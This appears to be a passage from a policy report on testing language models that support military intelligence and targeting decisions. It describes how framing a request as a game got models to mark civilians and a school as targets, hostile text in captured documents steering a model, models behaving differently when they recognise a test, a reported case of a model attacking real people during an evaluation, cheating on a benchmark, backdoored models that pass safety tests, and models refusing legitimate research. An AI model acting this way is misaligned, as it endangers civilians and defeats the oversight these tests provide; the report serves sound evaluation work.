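In targeting, a seeded error could become dangerous. If a reviewer approves a false nomination and the software fails to withdraw it, the nomination moves to the next stage with a human approval attached. Each seeded error should therefore carry a hidden marker that blocks it from leaving the review screen, and the evaluator should test that block on a system with no connection to live target lists before planting any errors.

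## Testing against deception, leading questions and rewording

An adversary who knows that analysts use a language model can plant misleading reports in the files it works from. The model's average accuracy on untampered files is weak evidence of how accurate it will be on these. As an invented example, suppose a model is right about 95% of untampered files but only 20% of files that contain a planted report. If one file in a hundred contains a plant, overall accuracy is still just over 94%, and an evaluator could easily overlook the drop. But the adversary chooses which files to tamper with, and that 1% may cover the adversary's most valuable sites. An adversary who learns that the trick works will also use it more often. If a fifth of the files contain a planted report, accuracy falls to 80%.

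Older systems had the same weakness. US Marines got past a vision system that the Pentagon's research agency was developing to detect people, according to HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*. In 2024, researchers at the AI Now Institute warned that adversaries could easily game general-purpose models too, according to Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense*. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues argue that existing military benchmarks overestimate models, partly because they don't test them under the confusion of battle.

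An evaluator can run four tests on a single file with a known answer. This invented file concerns a bus depot:

- a human source's report from 2024 that an armed group keeps drones there
- a satellite image from May 2026 of covered trucks in the yard
- an intercepted call from June 2026 about "moving everything", which doesn't name the depot
- a local newspaper's photographs from July 2026, which show the whole depot full of buses and passengers

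Two experts agree that the file supports one conclusion, that the depot is probably no longer a drone store.

### Rewording the question and repeating the run

In the first test, the evaluator rewords the question without changing its meaning, reorders the reports, runs each version many times and counts how often the conclusion changes. Here are invented results for 20 runs with each of two wordings.

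| Wording | Still a store | No longer a store | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the depot still a drone store?" | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| "Has the depot stopped being a drone store?" | 2 | 16 | 2 |

"No" to the first question means the same as "yes" to the second, so the two rows should differ only by chance. Instead, the share of correct conclusions doubles from 40% to 80%. The 95% confidence interval for this 40-point difference is about 10 to 62 points, so the wording probably matters, but 20 runs are too few to measure its effect precisely.

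The evaluator has to separate the effect of the wording from ordinary variation between runs. If the evaluator took one run from each row, the conclusions would differ 62% of the time. But two runs of the same question would also differ about half the time, so the evaluator would learn almost nothing about the effect of the wording by asking each question once.

Taking the most common answer doesn't solve the problem either, because under the first wording "still a store" wins nine to eight. Staff who work from an existing list of drone stores will naturally ask the question that way. A model that called the depot a drone store in all 40 runs would also pass this test.

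The order of the reports matters in practice because the search program sets it. The evaluator can put the newspaper photographs first in half the runs and last in the other half, then compare the conclusions in the same way.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, measured how a model's behavior varied between runs and with changes to the prompt. Mistral 7B, a small open model, played eight countries in a 14-day wargame, and each action earned points for escalation. Over ten runs, scores ranged from about 1 to 12 and averaged 6.37. Adding fewer than 50 words to the prompt of about 1,800, to have the model first write down ideas for de-escalation, cut the average to 2.76. Reducing the randomness in the model's choice of words to nearly zero instead cut the average to 3.33 and narrowed the range to about 1 to 5.

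Current models may be more consistent than this one. An evaluator should still use the same randomness setting as the fielded system, because a lower setting would make the model look more consistent than it is in the field.

### Asking as a superior who already has an answer

Officers don't always ask neutral questions. In *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (Washington Technology, 2026), a former senior military official says the pressure to find targets grows during a conflict, until "you're demanding targets".

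For the second test, the evaluator writes three versions of the request. One is neutral, one adds that the colonel believes the depot is still a drone store, and one adds that he believes it isn't. The last two also state that the colonel has seen only the same four reports as the model. Without that statement, the model could reasonably treat his opinion as a sign of evidence it hasn't seen.

Evaluators measure how far the average stated probability moves from the neutral version. Suppose the model gives a 30% chance that the depot is still a store when the question is neutral, 60% when told the colonel believes it is and 25% when told he believes it isn't. His opinion that it is still a store has moved the judgement from "unlikely" to "likely" on ICD 203's scale without any new evidence. If the colonel then reads the assessment, he may take it as independent support for what he already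 thought.

The evaluator should also have the colonel object after the model has answered, first without giving a reason and then with a relevant new fact. A good model keeps its judgement in the first case and revises it in the second. Without the second case, a model that never revises its judgement would get full marks.

All four leading models in the War College's 2026 oral examination tended to give way when an examiner disagreed, which suggests that this risk is real. But the six older models in the calibration experiment were less confident in a user's answers than in their own, so an evaluator needs to measure the direction of the effect as well as its size.

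### Planting a false report

In the third test, the evaluator adds a false report to the file, such as a source's claim to have seen drones arrive at the depot yesterday. The text may give no sign that the claim is false, so the model shouldn't simply reject it. It should become less confident that the depot is no longer a store, and point out that the claim conflicts with the photographs. The evaluator records the change in probability and the share of runs in which the model points out the conflict.

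Some cases should contain a surprising report that is true and well supported. Otherwise, a model could do well by ignoring every report that contradicts the rest, even though it would miss true ones such as the group's return to the depot. Other cases should contain several planted reports from one source. If the file shows their common origin, together they should change the model's probability no more than one of them would. When the file doesn't show this, only a source audit is likely to reveal the common origin.

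An adversary can also write text to influence the model rather than the analyst. Because retrieved passages go into the same prompt as the user's request, a sentence in a captured document can affect the output as if the user had written it. To test for this, the evaluator compares the model's answers with and without the hostile text and checks whether the system warns the user. The evaluator should run these tests on an isolated system and restrict access to the test texts, because an adversary could use any that succeed.

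Public evidence on how easily language models can be manipulated is mostly general. An April article in Foreign Policy (2026) calls them "vulnerable to hacking and manipulation", and Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) makes the same point. Neither gives figures for how often hostile text in intelligence reports misleads a model, so an agency has to measure this itself.

### Removing the decisive report

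For the fourth test, the evaluator removes the newspaper photographs. The remaining reports don't settle the question, because the newest image dates from May and the call may be about another place. The model should become less certain and state that nobody has observed the depot since May.

Each test case needs some sign that a report is missing, such as an old date or a reference to a report that isn't in the file, because a model can't otherwise detect the gap.

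The evaluator also has to test the model with the complete file. If the model asks for more recent information in 14 of 20 runs without the photographs and in 12 of 20 runs with them, the request is mostly a stock phrase. The evaluator should give credit only when the model names the specific gap, and should report both figures.

### Vals AI and the game that changed the answer

The framing of a request can also determine whether a model does the task at all. The testing firm Vals AI asked models to find people and targets in drone and satellite images. The firm tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, reports that about half identified targets immediately and almost all did so when told the task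 was for a game.

For the drone images, Vals AI built a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine with soldiers, civilians, journalists and ambulances. Wilkins (2026), in *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers*, reports that GPT-6 Astra selected at least one target 6% of the time when asked directly and 92% of the time when the researchers called it a game. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 36% and 82%. The scenes also contained armoured vehicles and other military objects, so these figures measure willingness to select a target, not error. However, Vals AI (2026) reports in *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* that models often chose civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated.

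A third exercise, after the drone images and a simulated battlefield survey, used real satellite images of Minab taken before the strike on the school. EconoTimes reports the share of 32 trials in which each model marked the school as a target.

| Model | Direct request | Request framed as a game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 41% |
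| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 34% |

The game made no real difference to Claude Opus 5.5, since its results of 69% and 72% differ by only one trial out of 32. The OpenAI models' zeros are harder to interpret because the models may have recognised the school or may have declined to mark anything. An evaluator should count refusals separately and ask each model, in another run, what the building is. Drinkall's simulations couldn't test recognition because they labelled every civilian target correctly.

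The Vals AI study is useful to evaluators mainly as evidence that whether a model helps can depend on a statement it cannot check. Vals AI did not measure targeting accuracy in a deployed system, compliance with the law of war or performance in real US military workflows, and it did not ask the models to decide on strikes.

A legitimate user may therefore get unpredictable refusals. Suppose the model answers an officer who nominates the depot, but refuses when the analyst vetting the nomination asks whether civilians use the building, because the question mentions a strike. That refusal removes a safety check. Evaluators should collect legitimate requests, including ones meant to protect civilians, word each one several ways and count the refusals. They should test the exact version that staff will use, because suppliers may offer one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card*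 (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes such a pair and says that Fable's filters, which cover subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, will block some benign uses. In Vals AI's tests, no such filter blocked a request.

An agency can't rely on a model's refusals to prevent misuse, because a user can lie about the purpose. A military staff can also change the framing innocently, since it regularly runs exercises and may label them as such. The model might then help in an exercise and refuse in a real operation, or the reverse. Refusal rates may also change when the model is updated. Anthropic and OpenAI told TechCrunch that they were working on further safeguards or training in response to the study.

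### When the model recognises a test

"Evaluation awareness" is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of both kinds and asked which were tests. Their main score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Current models are newer than those tested and can probably do this at least as well.

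A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between the two settings. It also cites a finding that models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested.

Some newer evidence points the other way. In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line saying that a task was part of a benchmark. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while for Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one task. The true effect could be larger, because Fable 5.2 may have treated the task as a possible test even without the line.

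Anthropic's own audit found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of whether this made the behaviour better or worse.

During a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about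 whether this came from better training or from the models recognising the test.

Asking the model afterwards whether it noticed a test is a weak check. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the answer doesn't show what the model recognised while working. Reading the model's reasoning is more useful, but reveals only the suspicions it writes down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that mentioned being tested so often that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment.

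Researchers with access to a model's internals can suppress the signals associated with test awareness and see how the model's behavior changes. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). Evaluators without that access can make the test more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. The same study found that some models often refused legitimate research tasks.

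An intelligence agency has an advantage here because it can build tests from its own past requests. It can mix these with real traffic, check whether the model can tell them apart, and then, in half the runs, tell the model it is being tested to see whether the results change. The evaluator should count misbehavior even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, as Järviniemi and colleagues recommend. In their experiments, Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

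### "Off Target" and the case against alarm

*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, argues that a lack of trust will soon limit military use of AI more than a lack of ability. It examines misalignment, in which a system learns a different objective from the one its developers intended. In one experiment, a program learned to play a game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so its training never distinguished getting the coin from going right. When researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and kept going right.

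CNAS distinguishes misalignment from ordinary unreliability because misalignment can stay hidden until conditions change, and because a more capable system may pursue the wrong objective more effectively. Researchers at Anthropic trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared. Those models passed standard safety tests, and further safety training didn't remove the hidden behaviour. The four depot tests would find such a trigger only by luck, so CNAS also wants buyers to be able to verify how a developer trained its model.

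CNAS thinks the risk may be higher in war, where conditions are unfamiliar and an enemy is trying to disrupt the system. It contrasts this with the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But CNAS supports rapid adoption, and it concedes that models have so far behaved worse in experiments than in real use and that some experiments were contrived.

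The best reply is Panter's, in *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. It calls some safety claims "overblown" because the tests behind them don't resemble responsible use, though it doesn't address the CNAS paper directly. Nobody has to field a model without instructions, and the wargame experiment with Elbaum showed that a few added words can greatly reduce escalation. Excessive caution may also give less scrupulous rivals an advantage.

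The reply is right that a test without the fielded system's instructions and safeguards can exaggerate the danger, but the wargame result is weaker support than it looks. About six nuclear actions occurred in the ten ordinary games and none in the ten with the de-escalation prompt, but ten games could still pass without one if the true rate were as high as one game in four. If fewer than 50 words can more than halve the escalation score, a careless or hostile change of wording might raise it just as easily. And users can write such an instruction only for a problem they already know about, whereas CNAS is mainly worried about problems that testing hasn't revealed.

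Both sides want the government to test models itself instead of relying on suppliers. Paul Scharre, a CNAS executive who also wants faster adoption, wrote in March that assurance "will need to catch up" (Scharre 2026).

CNAS recommends a test in which a red team gets the same access as the model and tries to cause harm without being caught. Evaluators can run it without settling how likely misalignment is. In the depot case, the team could play a misaligned model by quietly leaving the newspaper photographs out of its summary to keep the depot on the target list. If that omission gets past the reviewers and the logs, the same omission made by mistake probably would too.

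## Deciding whether to field the system, and testing it afterwards

Users may miss most of the mistakes that come from old records, even when a system is well calibrated and easy to trace. Someone has to decide whether the system is good enough for a particular job, and how long that decision should stand.

### From measurements to a decision

Evaluators should set a minimum score for each measure in each role before they see any results. Otherwise, a buyer who likes the product will be tempted to lower whichever minimum it missed. A good score on one measure shouldn't make up for a failure on another. Accurate probabilities, for example, don't help an officer who needs to trace one doubtful judgement to its source.

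Approving a system with limits on its use makes sense when its failures cluster in cases that software can recognise and block, such as judgements based on a single source. If nobody can tell in advance which cases will go wrong, limits won't prevent the failures. The table uses invented results to show decisions about one system.

| Role | Test result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and summarising reports | Drops a needed caveat in 1% of summaries, against 3% for unaided analysts; every sentence links to its report | Approve |
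| Extracting facts | Names and places meet the minimum, but 8% of observation dates are really filing dates | Approve with limits: a person enters the dates |
| Drafting judgements | Judgements marked 80% are right 81% of the time with several independent sources, but 65% with one | Approve with limits: the software blocks drafts that rest on one source |
| Nominating or ranking targets | Reviewers catch 60% of the model's misreadings but 20% of errors that come from stale records | Refuse |

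The evaluator could reconsider the refusal if developers added a recent image of each building to the review screen and a new test showed that reviewers then caught the stale records.

A limit on the system's use should work even when staff forget it. An instruction to "take care with single-source reports" is weak, since physicians in Pakistan followed bad advice even after a 20-hour course. Each limit also needs its own test, because users may get around it by pasting reports into another program.

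An approval to use the system for summarising should state where the summaries can go, because a summary that reaches the target database can support a target nomination, as in the warehouse example. The approval should also name the model version, prompt, databases, region and daily workload that the tests covered.

The people who decide whether to field a system should not depend on its vendor for their evidence. The Pentagon currently relies on benchmarks that vendors provide, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). Jordan Kane is an AI policy fellow, and Hamza Chaudhry works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI.

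### An error budget for 1,000 nominations a day

An error budget estimates how many mistakes remain after each check. Suppose that a system produces 1,000 nominations a day and that 5% of them, or 50, are wrong. (All the figures in this budget are invented.)

| Review | Share of remaining mistakes caught | Wrong nominations left each day |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 50 |
| One reviewer | 60% | 20 |
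| One reviewer, then an independent second reviewer | 60% | 8 |
| One reviewer, then a second who relies on the same stale record | 20% | 16 |

Both kinds of second reviewer take the same time, but the independent one removes 12 mistakes a day and the other removes four.

At 20 seconds per nomination, the pace one officer described in Gaza, one person could review the whole list in a 5.6-hour shift. At 20 minutes per nomination, the review would take 333 hours, or about 42 people working eight-hour shifts, and a second review would need nearly as many people again. If the evaluator measured the 60% catch rate at 20 minutes per nomination, the agency can't assume the same rate when it has only enough reviewers to spend 20 seconds on each.

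Kane and Chaudhry report that intelligence officials have publicly set a goal of 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions an hour with Maven. If each decision got 20 minutes of review, 333 people would have to be reviewing at any one time.

An agency can also start from the number of mistakes it will tolerate and calculate the workload. If it wants at most one wrong nomination a day to get past two independent reviewers, the system can produce no more than 125 nominations a day. Reviewing each one twice, at 20 minutes per review, takes 83 hours of work a day, or 11 people. A daily cap is more dependable than an instruction to review carefully, because software can enforce it.

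Both the error rate and the catch rate are estimated from samples. If the 5% error rate comes from 15 mistakes in 300 test cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. If the 60% catch rate comes from 100 seeded errors, the true rate could be as low as 50%. With an 8% error rate and a 50% catch rate, one reviewer would let through 40 wrong nominations a day instead of 20. A first approval should use these worse figures, and the agency can relax the limits if further testing supports that.

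Nominations that pass review are still subject to a no-strike check, a collateral damage estimate and legal advice. These can count as further checks in the budget only if they use separate information. A no-strike check does not if its list was built from the same building records.

### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

Even a very small error budget doesn't show that the strikes are lawful, because international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) sets duties for each attack. Three of these duties affect what an evaluator should test.

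Distinction means that forces may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. An evaluator's definition of a correct answer therefore has to match the legal category. Affiliation with Hamas, the standard reportedly used to check Lavender, was too broad.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the commander expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Deciding what is excessive is partly a value judgement, so it has no answer key. But evaluators can test the factual estimates that go into the judgement, such as whether the system accurately estimates how many people are in a building and changes its estimate between a school day and a holiday.

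Sarah Shoker, a former OpenAI team lead, and Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, warn in Opinio Juris that turning such assessments into numerical thresholds can steer commanders towards the machine's choice. An evaluator can test this by showing some officers only the casualty estimate and others the same estimate labelled "within limits", then comparing how often each group approves the strike.

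Precaution requires forces to do everything feasible to verify a target and reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack when it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. To test this, an evaluator can wait until a strike on a building is approved, add a report that children are using the building, and time how long the report takes to reach someone who can stop the strike. The evaluator should run this test in a simulation that isn't connected to live operations.

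Shoker and Dorsey argue that technology can raise the legal standard by making extra precautions feasible. If software can find a recent image of a building in seconds, a force will struggle to justify striking without looking at one. The evaluation results could also matter, because an agency whose tests showed that a recent image exposes most stale records can't easily claim later that it had no reason to check.

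### When to test again

An approval stops being reliable when the system or its surroundings change.

| Change | What may be different | Smallest sensible retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Any of the earlier measurements | All stored test cases, then seeded errors with real users |
| New data source or database | Age of entries, hidden copies of one source | Source audit, and cases that pair old and new evidence |
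| New prompt or search settings | Conclusions, refusals, reports retrieved | Stored cases, with several wordings of each question |
| New theatre | Dialect, terrain, share of candidates that are real targets | New local cases and a new estimate of the base rate |
| Faster pace or lower threshold | Reviewers' catch rate, precision among added names | Seeded errors at the new pace, and a sample of the added names |

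*The Artificial Intelligence Weapons Accountability and Risk Evaluation AWARE Act* (2024), from Senator Welch's office, describes a bill that would have written one of these triggers into law. The bill would have required the Pentagon to assess the risks of weapons, and of decision-support systems that directly support targeting, every year and whenever an underlying AI model changed. ICD 505 already requires intelligence agencies to keep testing, though they choose how often.

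Suppliers can also change a model without clearly renaming it. An agency can watch for this by running the same 50 cases every day. If a model that normally gets 47 right gets only 41 right one day, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a model with an unchanged 6% error rate would do that badly on fewer than one day in 200. The agency should keep these cases from the supplier, who might otherwise train the model on them.

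Retesting takes much less time if the agency has prepared for it. Software can run several hundred stored cases on a new model overnight, and experts can grade the answers within a week or two. The test with users described earlier needs 120 analysts to review 60 cases each, which would take 2,400 hours at 20 minutes per case. An agency could therefore approve a new model for summarising within a month, but would find it hard to approve one for nominating targets that quickly.

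### Running the new model beside the old one

Before switching models, an agency can run the new model on the same live files as the old one and hide the new model's answers from operational staff. Software engineers often call this shadow mode. The hidden assistant in the Spanish trial of family doctors worked similarly.

1. Copy each request and its retrieved documents to both models.
2. Send the old model's output to users as usual, and the new model's to a separate store that no operational software can read.
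3. Have experts judge the cases on which the models disagree, without knowing which model gave which answer.
4. Have them also judge a random sample of the cases on which the models agree.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the models answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions about buildings and disagree on 70. The experts find that the new model was right on 45 of these and the old one on 25, so the new model gets 20 more answers right per 1,000. The experts then check 100 of the 930 questions on which the models agreed and find that both were wrong on five. This suggests that the models share about 47 mistakes, more than twice the difference between them, which the experts would have missed if they had checked only the disagreements.

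An agent may run searches or change records, so it needs more isolation than a model that only writes text. In shadow mode, it should work on copies of the databases and have no way to send messages or alter live lists.

The agency also needs a rule for what to do if the hidden model's output suggests a serious mistake, for example by identifying a building as a school after the old model has nominated it as a target. Ignoring this would be indefensible, but staff shouldn't treat the untested output as a finding. The evaluator can ask the vetting analysts to recheck the building from the original sources, record the request, and exclude the case from any later measurement of how well those analysts do unprompted.

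Shadow mode can't show how users will react to the new model, so the agency still needs a test with seeded errors. Users will have learned how the old model tends to behave, and Kahn's warning about the period just after a switch applies. It is safer to move a small group over first and keep the old model available in case the agency has to switch back.

### Why strike assessments give biased feedback

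Once a system is in use, treating assessments of completed strikes as ground truth tends to make the system look better than it is. Forces strike only the nominated targets that passed review, so they never learn whether the rejected nominations were right. A crater also shows that the weapon hit the intended building, but not what the building was used for.

Suppose a force strikes 100 buildings nominated as ammunition stores, and 80 of them are stores. Secondary explosions confirm 40 of the 80. The other 60 strikes leave no clear evidence, and 20 of those hit buildings that weren't stores. The nominations will look 100% accurate whether analysts leave out the unclear cases or assume they were correct, although the true figure is 80%.

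Analysts may also use the record that led to a strike when they assess the strike's damage, which makes them more likely to repeat the record's mistake. Evidence of civilian deaths often comes from people outside the force. Shoker and Dorsey report that Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war. They add that Airwars's later investigation of a Pentagon report illustrates a gap between claims of precision and acknowledged civilian harm.

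An agency can get better feedback by checking a random sample of nominations, including rejected ones, against a new observation before any strike. It should record unclear outcomes as unknown and let people outside the strike unit review them. If developers instead retrain or recalibrate the model on strike assessments, they will make it overconfident.

### The American rules in 2026

Few current US rules set a specific test that a language model must pass before it can support targeting. The AI strategy memorandum issued in January by the Department of War (2026) requires the department's AI office to arrange with suppliers for new models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and this is to be "a primary procurement criterion". A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive requirements not set by statute. The memorandum lists test and evaluation among the "blockers"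 to rapid fielding, alongside data sharing, contracting and security authorisations.

In a speech quoted by Air University, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that barriers including test and evaluation "are now treated as operational risks". Shoker and Dorsey present the remark as describing safety and legal practices, but the quoted passage doesn't mention legal review. An evaluator should find out which of an agency's testing requirements are set by statute, since the board can't waive those.

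The strategy calls for measures of AI use and mission impact, which will largely determine future funding. Usage is easy to count but is a poor measure of quality, because staff may use a system more once they stop checking it. A programme could therefore receive more funding even though its reviewers have become worse at catching mistakes.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification of AI systems. It defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance under varied circumstances, including outside the intended ones, so a test limited to expected conditions would cover only reliability.

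Standard test methods for national security AI were due for review by early October. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum doesn't identify an office responsible for assurance or direct funding to it. The memorandum does make the head of the National Security Agency and the Director of National Intelligence responsible for the test methods, and it calls for a test range if Congress provides the money. The goal of deploying new models within a month comes from the January strategy. Kane and Chaudhry write that the memorandum requires agencies to do this, but its public text contains no such deadline.

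NSPM-11 also ordered that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, be revised within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The version issued under the previous administration, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. A model that drafts a target list for a person to approve can fall outside it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive has no specific testing protocols for the newer technology.

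CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software should itself count as a weapon system if it fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. That would bring much more software under the directive, although an assistant that only summarises reports might still fall outside it. An evaluator should check for a later version of the directive before relying on the 2023 text.

The Pentagon has cut the offices that could do the testing. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of major weapons, and by law no weapon can go into full production without its approval. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to drop work that the law didn't require. CBS News reported a cut in civilian staff from 118 to 30. Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* adds that the order kept 15 military staff, ended contractor support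 and was expected to save $300 million.

In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the testing office has dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list, and the AI office's own assurance team has lost staff too.

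The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025, according to Pentagon figures reported by Shoker and Dorsey. The Pentagon says that the centre developed a layer of civilian information for Maven and an AI assistant that cut the time needed to validate such information by 97% in an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified this. The 97% figure also measures only time, and an assistant that saved that time by accepting old records would make civilians less safe.

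Congress may add rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill with provisions on autonomous weapons and military AI, including a study of whether AI use erodes essential military skills. The bill's prospects were uncertain in July. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to put safeguards in the 2027 defence bill. Last year's defence act authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to oversee AI, but Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three.

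### What the Anthropic dispute shows

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to drop two contractual limits, one on lethal autonomous weapons and one on domestic mass surveillance. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reports that the administration designated the company a supply-chain risk in March.

Neither limit would have required a test of how well Claude supports human decisions about targets. Shoker and Dorsey criticise such "red lines" more broadly, saying they draw attention to extreme cases and away from the decision-support tools that companies are already helping to build. An agency can't treat a supplier's restrictions on some uses as evidence that the permitted ones are safe. Under the January strategy, the department must seek models free from usage policies that could limit lawful military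 uses, but the lack of such policies isn't evidence of quality either.

The dispute also shows that a model can leave service for reasons unrelated to its performance. Kane and Chaudhry report that on 1 May the Pentagon expanded the list of suppliers for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Having more suppliers makes the sudden loss of one less damaging, but it also means more testing. If each of the eight released a new model every three months, evaluators would face 32 new models a year, or about one every 11 days. They could run stored cases on every model, but they would have to concentrate tests with users on the few models the agency intends to field.

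NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz, connects this clause to the dispute. Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, thinks the clause settles who controls a fielded system but leaves open who decides what use is lawful. The clause also helps evaluators, because a supplier that must ask before changing a model gives the agency time to test the change.

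### Speed against testing

Delaying a new model can do harm because the process already in use makes mistakes too. In the earlier example of 1,000 nominations a day with two independent reviewers, if a new model lowered the error rate from 5% to 3%, the wrong nominations that get through would fall from 8 to 4.8 a day. Each month of delay would then let about 96 more through. But if the new model had an error rate of 7%, fielding it a month early would let about 96 more through instead. Nobody knows before a test which is true, but waiting a year for the result can do a lot of harm if the new model turns out to be better.

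Department of War leaders also argue that military AI is a race and that forces can't rely on models that are months or years old. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* warns that a department with fewer people and no AI tools to make up for the lost staff could end up with "the worst of both worlds". It gives the example of operations centres that help defend the United States from missiles, where slow work can also be dangerous.

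Kane and Chaudhry accept much of this. They call the removal of old barriers overdue, but argue that waivers can't make up for a lack of engineers, computing power or test methods. In the most recent public figures, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. They say nobody knows whether the gap has closed since, or how many of Maven's identifications over Iran were right. The 2024 figures are too old to show that the current system is inaccurate, and they measure computer vision rather than language models, but they do support the demand for a new measurement.

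Kane and Chaudhry are less convincing when they argue that testing will speed up adoption because operators bypass systems they don't trust. Maven's users roughly doubled between January and September 2026 without any published error rates, so poor testing has evidently not kept people away. Experiments on reliance suggest that people often trust a system too much, which is a better reason to test it.

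Kane and Chaudhry's most useful proposal separates two checks that both delay new models. Authority to operate, a security approval to run software on a government network, can take 12 to 18 months. Capability evaluation establishes whether the software does its job. They would make security approvals provisional and faster, but would not allow a model into a targeting cell until its accuracy had been demonstrated against human analysts. If the security approval accounts for most of the delay, the Pentagon can save a lot of time without weakening the evaluation.

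The *AI Guardrails Act* (Senator Slotkin's office, 2026) takes a similar middle position, calling for AI "at speed and at scale" but also for "verified and validated" systems. In a letter about the revision of Directive 3000.09, Senator Gallego (Senator Gallego's office, 2026) warned that haste can also reduce military advantage, because an accident with a hastily fielded system could lose the US access to bases or airspace. He also asked how the update would prevent friendly fire, including from systems that recommend targets.

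Shoker and Dorsey would go further, requiring states to prove before deployment that a targeting system can operate within the law, and companies to supply the information needed for that proof. The test would have to cover the model, data, screen, operators, command structure and pace of work together, because a model that does well on a static benchmark may fail when people have only seconds to judge its output. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September raised the concern that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control.

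The case for testing the whole system is strong, because the experiments on reliance show that a model's accuracy alone doesn't predict what its users will do. Shoker and Dorsey's evidence on civilian deaths is weaker. The death toll in Iran casts doubt on claims of precision, but it can't show whether the software increased or reduced deaths without an estimate of how many civilians would have died in the same campaign planned without AI.

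The state should carry the burden of proof, because it chooses the targets, controls the classified data and can run the tests. But no test can prove that a system will never cause an unlawful strike. Even 300 correct answers in a row are consistent with an error rate of nearly 1%. A workable burden of proof would require the state to publish, or show to an outside body with security clearance, the error rate it will accept, evidence that the staff and the model together meet it, and a comparison with staff who work without the model.

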